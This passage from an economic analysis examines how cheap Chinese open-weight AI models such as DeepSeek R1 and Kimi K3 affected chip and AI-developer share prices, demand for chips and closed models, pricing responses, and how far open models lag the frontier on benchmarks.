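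The other Chinese companies in the table support this reading. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weight models, but they can earn money from them through cloud services, phones or existing customers. Z.ai and MiniMax depend much more on the models themselves. K3 did not undercut Z.ai on price, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was already much cheaper. Goldman Sachs attributed the fall in Z.ai and MiniMax shares partly to doubts about whether any Chinese developer could stay in first place, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*.

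Taboga warns that these returns do not measure the effect of either release. Companies were reporting their profits during both windows, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Such news could have deepened the falls or partly offset them, so he does not treat the falls even as upper limits on the effect. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be too thin to give reliable prices.

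The case that K3 caused the fall in American chip shares is weak, because they were already falling before its launch. The PHLX chip index lost 5.8% over Thursday 16 and Friday 17 July 2026. It fell 1.6% on Friday (van Doorn's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026)), so it must have fallen about 4.3% on Thursday, and at least part of that came before the launch. The index had also dropped about 13% earlier in July, including a 4.65% fall on 7 July after Samsung's strong results failed to satisfy investors (Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026)).

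Z.ai's 35.1% fall needs a similar correction. Its 28.49% fall on Friday implies a fall of about 9% on Thursday, which K3 could not have caused because Hong Kong trading closed before the launch. Friday's fall was still the company's largest in one day, and it came hours after a rival released K3. K3 caused this fall more clearly than any other loss in July 2026.

Another weakness in Taboga's contrast is that Z.ai and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025, so they could not have appeared among the losers. R1 may also have reduced what investors would have paid for Chinese developers, but the two companies had no share prices that could have shown it. The comparison is more reliable for Nvidia, which was listed both times and lost far more after R1.

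### Why reported losses differ

Much of the disagreement between news reports comes from the period each one covers. Z.ai's fall has at least five versions:

| Period | Fall in Z.ai's shares |
|---|---|
| Lowest point during 17 July | about 30% |
| Close on 16 July to close on 17 July | 28.49% |
| Close on 15 July to close on 17 July | 35.1% |
| Close on 16 July to close on 20 July | 42% |
| June level to close on 20 July | about 70% |

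Tolomia (2026) gave the first figure and Taboga the third. The others come from China AI Dispatch or follow from its daily figures. Reports published during trading also vary. Choe reported Nvidia down 2.8% on the morning of 17 July, while Gordon reported it down 1.2% a few hours later.

The reports give the same day and percentage for the fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025, but different dollar losses in market value. The Washington Times (2025) put the loss at $560 billion, while many headlines rounded it up to $600 billion. Differences in the share count or the time of the estimate could explain the gap.

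Two larger estimates of the losses are hard to reconcile with the percentage falls. Taboga's references include a TechTimes headline that K3 wiped $3.3 trillion from chip stocks. A 6.7% fall in world semiconductor shares would produce that loss only if they had been worth about $49 trillion beforehand, which is not plausible, so the figure probably covers several weeks of losses. ChinaTechNews quoted an analyst's estimate that K3 cut $314 billion from the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if both had fallen by 5%, they would need to have been worth over $6 trillion combined, which does not fit the futures prices in Taboga's table.

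### Studies that estimate abnormal returns

Zhao's study, a preliminary draft from July 2025, gives the most detailed estimates for R1. It covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and calculates expected returns from a three-factor model, which adjusts for overall market movements, company size and share price relative to book value. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. This drop is much smaller than Nvidia's, probably because the group includes many computer and electronics companies that have little to do with AI data centres.

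Zhao mainly studies companies that use AI. Of 3,474 US-listed firms outside the AI supply chain, 733 had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. Their shares gained about 1.2% relative to those of the other firms. The gain was larger for small firms and for firms with more to lose from a leak of confidential data, which could now run a strong model on their own machines. The market model gave a similar result. The same test showed no effect on the days before R1.

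This is evidence that investors expected R1 to move profits towards AI users as well as reduce suppliers' profits. Zhao values the users' gain at $200 billion by multiplying the combined value of all 733 firms by 1.2%. That is probably too high, because large firms account for most of the combined value and small firms' shares reacted more strongly. The statistical confidence is also open to question, because all the firms experienced the same event on the same days. Shocks that hit similar companies together make the 3,474 observations less informative than the same number of independent ones.

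*Silicon Disruption* (2025) also finds a significant negative reaction to R1 among American semiconductor shares. *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns* (Adelabu and Popoola, 2026) examines daily returns for Nvidia, AMD and Intel from 2015 to March 2025. It finds that daily swings grew more after bad AI news, such as DeepSeek's arrival, than after good news.

### How a small change in forecasts can cut a share price by 17%

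A share's value depends on profits many years ahead, so a small change in long-term growth can have a large effect. The simplest formula assumes that a company's payments to shareholders grow at a constant rate forever:

value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a chip company will pay its shareholders $100 million next year. They require a return of 10% a year and expect the payments to grow by 6% a year. The company is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.06), or $2.5 billion. If they lower their growth forecast to 5.2%, it is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.052), or $2.08 billion. That is 17% less, although next year's payment is unchanged and the payment ten years later is only 7% lower.

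Companies with high expected growth are the most sensitive to cuts in that expectation. If shareholders had expected growth of 2%, the same cut of 0.8 percentage points would have reduced the company's value by 9%. Nvidia's 4.6% fall in July 2026 corresponds to a cut of about 0.2 points from the original expected growth of 6%.

The formula exaggerates the effect of slower growth because it treats the lower growth rate as permanent. It still shows that investors could justify the fall in January 2025 without expecting chip orders to collapse, though it cannot show that their new forecast was right.

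### Was it an overreaction?

Within a day, many on Wall Street called the January 2025 fall overdone (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). One explanation is a crowded trade, in which so many investors hold the same shares that a little bad news makes them all sell at once. This partly fits, because two of the losers, Vistra and Constellation, had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024. But Palantir, the best performer, was down only 7% by mid-afternoon after gaining 340% in 2024. Palantir sells software that uses AI models, so cheaper models could help it. Investors seem to have distinguished between companies that supply computing power and companies that use it.

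Nvidia's slow recovery suggests that the fall was not pure panic. Its shares dropped from about $143 to $118 on 27 January and rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss. They did not close above their old level until June 2025, after a wider market fall over tariffs in the spring. Hansen and Alpert (2025) reported in *AI Stock Rout* that Morningstar kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The shares were about 10% above that estimate before the fall and 9% below it afterwards.

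The rebound is therefore evidence that investors overreacted somewhat, but not that the fall had no basis. Zhao also found that the gains of AI-using companies did not reverse over the following month. A full recovery months later is weaker evidence of overreaction, because by then investors had learned more about demand for chips.

The crowded-trade explanation is stronger for 2026. The PHLX index had doubled in the first half of the year. Z.ai's shares had risen over 1,100% by mid-July, and at times the company was worth $127.6 billion, about 1,200 times the previous year's revenue of $106 million (Fortune, 2026). The shares were also volatile before K3. They fell 45% in the two weeks to 12 June, as the date neared when some early investors could sell (*AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near*, Caixin, 2026). On 22 June they rose as much as 40%.

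Z.ai's shares fell further on Monday, the next trading day, whereas a brief panic would suggest a rebound. Even after that loss, the company was worth roughly 500 times its revenue. Almost all of that value depended on future success, so losing first place among open-weight developers could reasonably change investors' expectations a great deal.

### Why other releases caused less alarm

A low training cost alone has not moved markets. UBS noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B cost only $3 million to train in 2023. DeepSeek published V3's low training cost in December 2024, a month before the crash. Kimi K2 Thinking, also reported to be cheap to train, arrived in November 2025, but eight months later Gordon described K3 as possibly the second DeepSeek shock, which suggests that K2 Thinking had not caused one. R1 stood out because it matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests and its app topped the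 download chart, so many investors heard about DeepSeek's costs for the first time.

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, had much in common with R1. It was cheap and close to the frontier, and it could run on Huawei's chips, which might have worried Nvidia's shareholders. Gordon reported that it did not shock markets as much as its predecessor. Investors had waited a long time for V4 and already knew that DeepSeek could build good models cheaply. K3 was more of a surprise because many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months.

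Investors can also react to cheaper AI when no rival model is involved. In 2026 they sold chip shares over TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a running model keeps in memory. Competition from China cannot explain that sell-off. As with R1, investors worried that developers would need less hardware for the same work.

Z.ai and MiniMax, whose shares fell after Moonshot AI released K3, had previously gained from new models of their own. Z.ai rose 30% earlier in 2026 after releasing GLM-5, and MiniMax rose 11% after updating its model, according to CNBC. Investors were rewarding whichever developer had just moved ahead, which left both companies exposed when Moonshot overtook them.

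## Did cheaper models cut demand for chips or for closed models?

Demand for both chips and closed models kept growing. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 2.6 times its level in the quarter after R1's release, and customers were using many more tokens from closed models. But open-weight models accounted for most of the growth in token use on the OpenRouter marketplace, and OpenAI and Anthropic began cutting some prices in July 2026.

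### The Jevons effect

Whether cheaper AI lowers total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Spending is price multiplied by use, so halving the price raises spending only if use more than doubles. This happens when the elasticity is above one, and is called the Jevons effect. With an elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies use by 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5) and raises spending by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, use grows by only 41% and spending falls by 29%.

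Companies that set a fixed budget in dollars and spend all of it have an elasticity of exactly one, because when tokens get cheaper they buy more and their bill stays the same. Uber may be close to this. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said it had used up a year's AI budget in a quarter and had to adjust, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

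Demand for chips also depends on why the price fell. If it fell in line with the chip time needed per token, the same condition applies to chips. If the seller accepted a smaller profit margin instead, each token takes as much chip time as before, so any extra use requires more chips. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) attributes the price gap between open and closed models mainly to competition among the companies that host open models. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. To the extent that this is right, cheap open-weight models threaten Nvidia less than their prices suggest.

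The research firm Morningstar found that the price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, presumably per million tokens, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Use would have had to grow 34-fold to keep spending level. On OpenRouter, it grew 109-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, enough to triple spending at those prices. This comparison is rough because Morningstar's average price may not match the mix of models on OpenRouter, and the marketplace also gained customers for reasons other than price.

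### Chip sales and capital spending

Nvidia's revenue is the most direct measure of demand for AI chips. The table combines figures from Taboga and NVIDIA.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Revenue grew 86% in the year to April 2026 and 103% in the year to October. The last quarter in the table fell almost entirely after K3's launch, though customers had probably ordered many of that quarter's chips before the launch. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year, so it did not have to offer deep discounts to sell them.

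Nvidia's orders better indicate what it expected next. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia is unlikely to have signed those contracts if K3 had made its customers cautious.

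The largest of those customers were also spending more. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this went on AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and about 35% of Google's technical investment went on data centres rather than servers and networking equipment.

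In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend a total of more than $640 billion that year. The total rose to $720–745 billion by July and was $720–740 billion in October. The only cut after July was $5 billion at Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Meta raised the lower end of its range even though it expected to make Muse, its AI system, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Its managers evidently did not expect this to reduce the company's need for hardware.

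Capital spending reflects what executives expect customers to want, and they can be wrong. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year before. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

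### Other explanations for the growth

These figures rule out the simplest version of the fear behind the January 2025 sell-off, which was that developers would soon need fewer chips. They do not prove that cheap models caused the growth, because nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold without R1 or K3.

Several other causes contributed. Reasoning models and agents became more common, which raised the number of tokens used per task for developers of both expensive and cheap models. Developers were also training larger models.

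Much of the demand for chips came from closed developers. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Since late 2025, it has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power, so part of their investment depends on its success.

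Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds and to industrial and other business customers fit the Jevons explanation better. They rose 195% in the year to October 2026, compared with 71% for sales to the largest cloud companies. Smaller clouds host many open-weight models, but some also rent capacity to closed developers, and Nvidia's published figures do not separate the two uses.

Supply shortages could also hide a loss of demand. If customers are waiting for chips, a cheaper model can shorten the queue without reducing Nvidia's sales.

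### Closed models: more use and a smaller share

Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four American developers' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

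Use of the four developers' closed models grew 39-fold over the 18 months. Their share fell by only two percentage points in the first year after R1's release. Almost all of the decline came in the next six months, when their volume nearly tripled but everyone else's grew almost 16-fold.

K3 cannot explain much of that decline, because the last week in the table began only four days after its launch. The five most-used models on OpenRouter that month came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios. All five were open-weight, and none came from Moonshot AI.

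Chinese models processed about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review. The share was lower among American companies, where it stayed above 30% every week from early February and peaked at 46%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. Customers outside the United States must therefore have used Chinese models more heavily than American companies did.

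OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled between 0.3% and 1.1% of paid model use in 2025. Its customers choose it to compare models and switch between them, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's data do not include chatbot subscriptions. The data also omit open-weight models that companies run on their own machines, so they miss some use of both closed and open-weight models.

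Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. Customers had moved their cheap, high-volume work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

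Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of demand for closed models, because they cover the company's sales worldwide. Anthropic published them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned share sale. Mint reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. The operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion to $693 million, and the company made a small operating profit in the second quarter.

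Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth then slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak. Together with the half-year total, those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Anthropic therefore added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, while customers were moving work to cheaper models. The slowdown is consistent with those models taking sales, but a company growing this fast would probably have slowed anyway.

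Anthropic warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. It earns substantially all of its revenue from AI tools, unlike Google or Meta, which could fall back on advertising. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company would have much less to sell if it stopped improving its models.

The computing contracts make this riskier. The $417 billion equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, or about six years at the pace of the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates the total at roughly $800 billion, and Yeni Şafak explains that this larger total includes contracts that are only planned or that Anthropic could cancel. If cheap rivals forced prices down, Anthropic would still owe the committed part.

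No comparable figures exist for OpenAI. It had filed its paperwork confidentially and by October 2026 had put off its listing until 2027.

### Why did buyers pay six times more?

Nagle and Yue studied how customers chose between open and closed models. They collected daily prices and token counts for each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, then matched the models with scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

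Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and their price was on average 16% of the closed models' price. Based on the study's summer averages of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, the figure is about 12%. These averages depend on which models people used, so part of the price gap exists because customers of closed developers chose larger models.

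To allow for such differences, the researchers compared open and closed models with similar prices and test scores. The open models were used 63% to 88% less. The estimate became less certain when the researchers let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. They describe the result as a correlation because reputation or reliability could also affect use.

They then simulated switching customers from closed models to open ones. For every closed model and every week from June to August, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. If one existed, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67% and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2. Depending on the benchmark and the rule for choosing a replacement, the switch would have cut customers' total spending on OpenRouter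 by 57% to 80%, with a median of 71%.

Applying the median to an estimated market of $35.1 billion gives forgone savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other estimates of market size and savings give a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The $24.8 billion is much less certain than the prices behind it. It assumes that the whole market behaved like a platform with perhaps half a per cent of the market's revenue. The market estimate starts from $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumes exponential growth, with spending about three times as high in the second half. Customers could also have saved some of the money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model. The total is not necessarily waste, because test scores don't measure reliability, safety or legal protection, and a customer who values these may have good reason to pay more.

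Some buyers were probably mistaken or out of date. Nagle and Yue met companies that believed an open model would reveal their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a foreign-trained model running on the company's own machines. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so he may be more inclined than others to see such beliefs as errors.

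Their data end in September 2025, before most of the shift on OpenRouter. Customers who had ignored a price gap for a year began to respond to it in 2026. Better open models and rising AI bills are two likely reasons.

### What customers buy besides a model

According to Taboga, the premium exists because customers usually buy a complete service. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code includes software that chooses what to put in the prompt, runs the model repeatedly, calls other programs and handles errors. The seller also provides search, data centres and promises about security and support. A company that downloads an open-weight model has to build or buy all of this.

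Selling these things together can also hide the price of the model. Jon Gordner runs Comment.io, a start-up making a document editor for programmers and AI agents. He told NPR that he stays with Anthropic and OpenAI partly because their monthly subscriptions include tokens at a large discount. He also expected that his company would need two or three weeks to repair a cheaper model's mistakes. He planned to look at Chinese models if the discounts ended.

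A company that switches models may have to rewrite prompts tuned to its old one, reconnect other software, set up new permissions and repeat its tests. Suppose this work costs $360,000. A company that cut its monthly bill from $200,000 to $20,000 would recover the money in two months, but one that cut its bill from $2,000 to $200 would need 200 months. The second company would keep its current model unless its switch were much simpler.

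The start-up Lindy had an unusually strong reason to replace Claude with DeepSeek's models in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that the company paid Anthropic more than it paid its about two dozen employees, and that DeepSeek's V4 was ten times cheaper. According to The Decoder, Crivello said he would return if Anthropic cut its prices, which suggests that he did not expect switching again to be hard.

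Most of the other companies that have disclosed their choices use several models. DoorDash gives simpler work to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). Its research lab found that both Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 did better than its previous Anthropic models, at a lower cost. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent with a Kimi model but sells the agent as its own product. In an interview for *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned against calling the trend a wholesale migration. He thought a company might well use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

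Mixed use helps explain how closed models could gain volume while losing share. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that as cheap models take over routine work, the best closed models become able to do new and more valuable tasks. Lambert also observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. If so, closed developers may find it hard to win back routine work with a small price cut.

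Trust matters most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies. They need to know where their data go and want a supplier that accepts legal responsibility when something fails, and model weights alone provide neither. Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence make many buyers more wary of services run from China.

An independent hosting company can meet some of these needs, though any hidden flaws in the weights would remain. Lindy uses DeepSeek's model through an American company with servers in the United States, so DeepSeek does not receive the emails of Lindy's customers. There is demand even among cautious customers. GLM-5.2 is among the five most-used models at LaunchLemonade, which provides AI agents to regulated industries, alongside Claude and ChatGPT, according to an earlier Quartz (2026) report.

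Customers who rely on a closed model risk losing access to it. In June 2026 an American government order led Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 for about three weeks. A customer running a model from downloaded weights would not have lost access.

Computing capacity matters too, as Moonshot AI's pause in new K3 subscriptions showed. Other companies could host the model once its weights were released, but its size limited how many could do so cheaply. Some customers who preferred K3 may have stayed with its American rivals because they could not get it. The pause also supports the case for continued chip demand, since Moonshot needed more hardware to turn a popular model into sales.

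### How American developers replied

In mid-July 2026, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told NPR that he expected American developers to respond to Chinese competition. Gordner thought the developers might have to raise prices as they prepared to sell shares. Within weeks, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). In September, Anthropic cut its Claude Opus prices by 20%.

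The sizes of the price cuts suggest that competition was strongest for routine work. OpenAI needs five times as much use of Luna to earn the same revenue, while Anthropic needs only 25% more use of Opus. Luna competes with open-weight models for routine work, which customers can move easily. Opus does harder work with fewer substitutes, although by October Moonshot AI was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. The 20% cut to Opus also does little for a customer like Lindy, which found a tenfold saving elsewhere.

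American developers also released new models quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3, and Opus 5 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was fast and cheap to run for its ability. Neither company could have trained a model in a few days, so at most they changed the launch date or price in response to K3. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models to release after a rival's launch, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

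The third reply was to publish weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Nvidia expanded its Nemotron family and published training data for some of its models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut in July 2026 with an open-weight model. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, but the first came out before R1 and so cannot have been a reply to it.

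Nvidia has the clearest motive to give models away, because anyone who runs Nemotron needs chips. Giving a model away is harder to justify for a company that sells access to models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs, based on data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers that publish weights must therefore expect a later gain or have another reason.

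### Open-source software in the 1990s

The closest precedent is open-source software, which spread through business computing in the 1990s. Established companies feared free programs would destroy their profits, but open-source and proprietary software both survived. Taboga attributes this partly to differences between customers. Organisations with skilled engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while most others preferred to pay for a finished product with support.

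Free software also made other products more valuable. Free web servers helped create the commercial internet, which needed databases and later cloud computing. Closed-source companies learned to earn money from open programs. Microsoft, once hostile to the Linux operating system, now offers it on its cloud, and Oracle bought the company behind MySQL, a free rival to its own database. Amazon and Google can earn money from open-weight AI models by renting out the computers that run them.

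The comparison with free software is weakest on cost. A copy of Linux costs almost nothing to run on a computer that its owner already has, whereas every answer from an AI model uses expensive chip time. Customers still pay for that time when the model is free, so more of the money goes to chipmakers and cloud companies than it did with free software.

Open-weight models also depend on a small number of companies. Volunteers could keep improving an open-source program after its sponsor left, but a new frontier model requires another costly training run. Nagle and Yue found that companies had made all the heavily used models in their data, open or closed. If Moonshot AI or DeepSeek kept its next model closed, customers could still use the old weights, but these would fall further behind every month.

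The software industry as a whole survived, but that doesn't mean a company will survive if its main product becomes free. Microsoft and Oracle had other products to sell and years to adapt. The leading American developers' closed models lost almost two-thirds of their share on OpenRouter in six months.

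## How far behind the frontier are the low-cost models?

In 2026, most overall estimates put the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, four to eight months behind the frontier. Estimates for Kimi K3 alone range from weeks to about six months because analysts used different tests and measured the lag differently. The gap shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows when the leaders release their next models, and the evidence shows no clear long-term trend.

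### Three ways to count a lag

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of lag that people often confuse. A backward-looking lag is a measurement of how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The figures below are backward-looking unless otherwise noted.

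In matching, the most direct method, the analyst looks up when a leading model first reached the follower's score. But models come out weeks or months apart, so the follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. The lag is shorter when counted from the stronger model's release than from the weaker one's.

A second method fits a trend line through each side's best models and measures the gap in time between the lines. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), fits its lines to every model since OpenAI's o1 that beat all earlier models from its own country. Trend lines depend less on when models happen to be released, but they are slow to reflect a real jump in performance.

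The third method converts a gap in points on one date into months by assuming a pace of progress at the frontier, so the estimate is only as accurate as that assumption.

### How item response theory puts many tests on one scale

All three methods need a single score for each model. A plain average of test results is a poor choice, because it treats a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one and works only if every model has taken every test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids both problems by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026) uses the simplest version:

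chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%. Software adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predicted results fit the real ones as closely as possible. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

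On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10 to the power of 460/400). On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It also estimates each benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A steep benchmark separates models of similar strength well. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores change as new results arrive. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's table from around the end of 2025 and 153.7 in a later one, a difference equal to more than a month of progress at the frontier.

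A single score summarizes a model well only if the model is about as strong in one subject as in the others. Kimi K3 compares much better with other models in frontend coding than in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it came first on Code Arena: Frontend, where people vote on web pages built by models, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%.

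### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, the model before K3, in April 2026. These scores come from Epoch AI's table of May 2026.

| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
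| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score higher than K2.6. It came out 153 days before K2.6, which puts K2.6 five months behind. Of the models released before Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro came closest, scoring 1.4 points below K2.6. Measured from GPT-5 Pro's release, the lag would be 6.4 months.

The points method converts a score gap into months using the frontier's rate of improvement. The frontier rose from 136.0 with o1-preview in September 2024 to 159.35 with GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 14 points a year. K2.6 was 7.75 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of nearly seven months at that rate. But GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after K2.6. On the day K2.6 was released, the leader was GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6.13 points ahead, a lag of just over five months. Making the comparison three days later therefore adds more than a month to the estimated lag.

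For DeepSeek R1, the two versions of matching give very different lags. Its score of 139.9 falls between the 136.0 of OpenAI's o1-preview and the 142.8 of o1. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 34 days after o1, so in January 2025 it was equally justified to say that DeepSeek was more than four months behind or about one.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 would have been over eight months behind, and at the top it would have beaten every rival in the table on its release day. The lag is less uncertain than this range implies, because an unusual result on a shared test tends to move the leaders' scores in the same direction.

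### Open against closed, and China against the United States

To account for that uncertainty, Epoch refits the whole index many times on random resamples of the test results. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent leader that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model, meaning that the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months.

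That rule favors the open-weight models. When Epoch required them to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

An average over days also differs from the lag on release day, because the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 had passed K2.5's level. By the end of March no open-weight model in Epoch's table had beaten K2.5, so the lag had grown to nearly eight months.

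Epoch also estimates the gap between countries. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The four-month minimum suggests that Epoch counts from the release of the last leading model that a Chinese model beat, since counting from o1 would put R1 only a month behind.

The two averages cover different periods and compare different groups, and the four-month figure uses the more generous matching rule, so they do not show that the lag fell from seven months to four. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 129.1, compared with 125.7 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. Meta's models therefore shortened the open-weight lag in those years, but not China's.

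By 2026, the open-weight models' lag behind the frontier and the Chinese models' lag had become nearly the same. Kimi K2.6 was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one, ahead of the closed Qwen 3.6 Max that Alibaba previewed on the same day. If Moonshot AI kept its next model closed, the open-weight lag would grow while China's stayed the same.

Cheap American models trail the frontier too. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026. It scored 148.7, a score GPT-5 had passed seven months earlier. A customer who wants a low price therefore gets a model several months behind the frontier, even from a leading developer. CAISI found V4 Pro slightly more capable than GPT-5.4 mini and cheaper to run on five of seven tests.

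### Why public tests flatter followers

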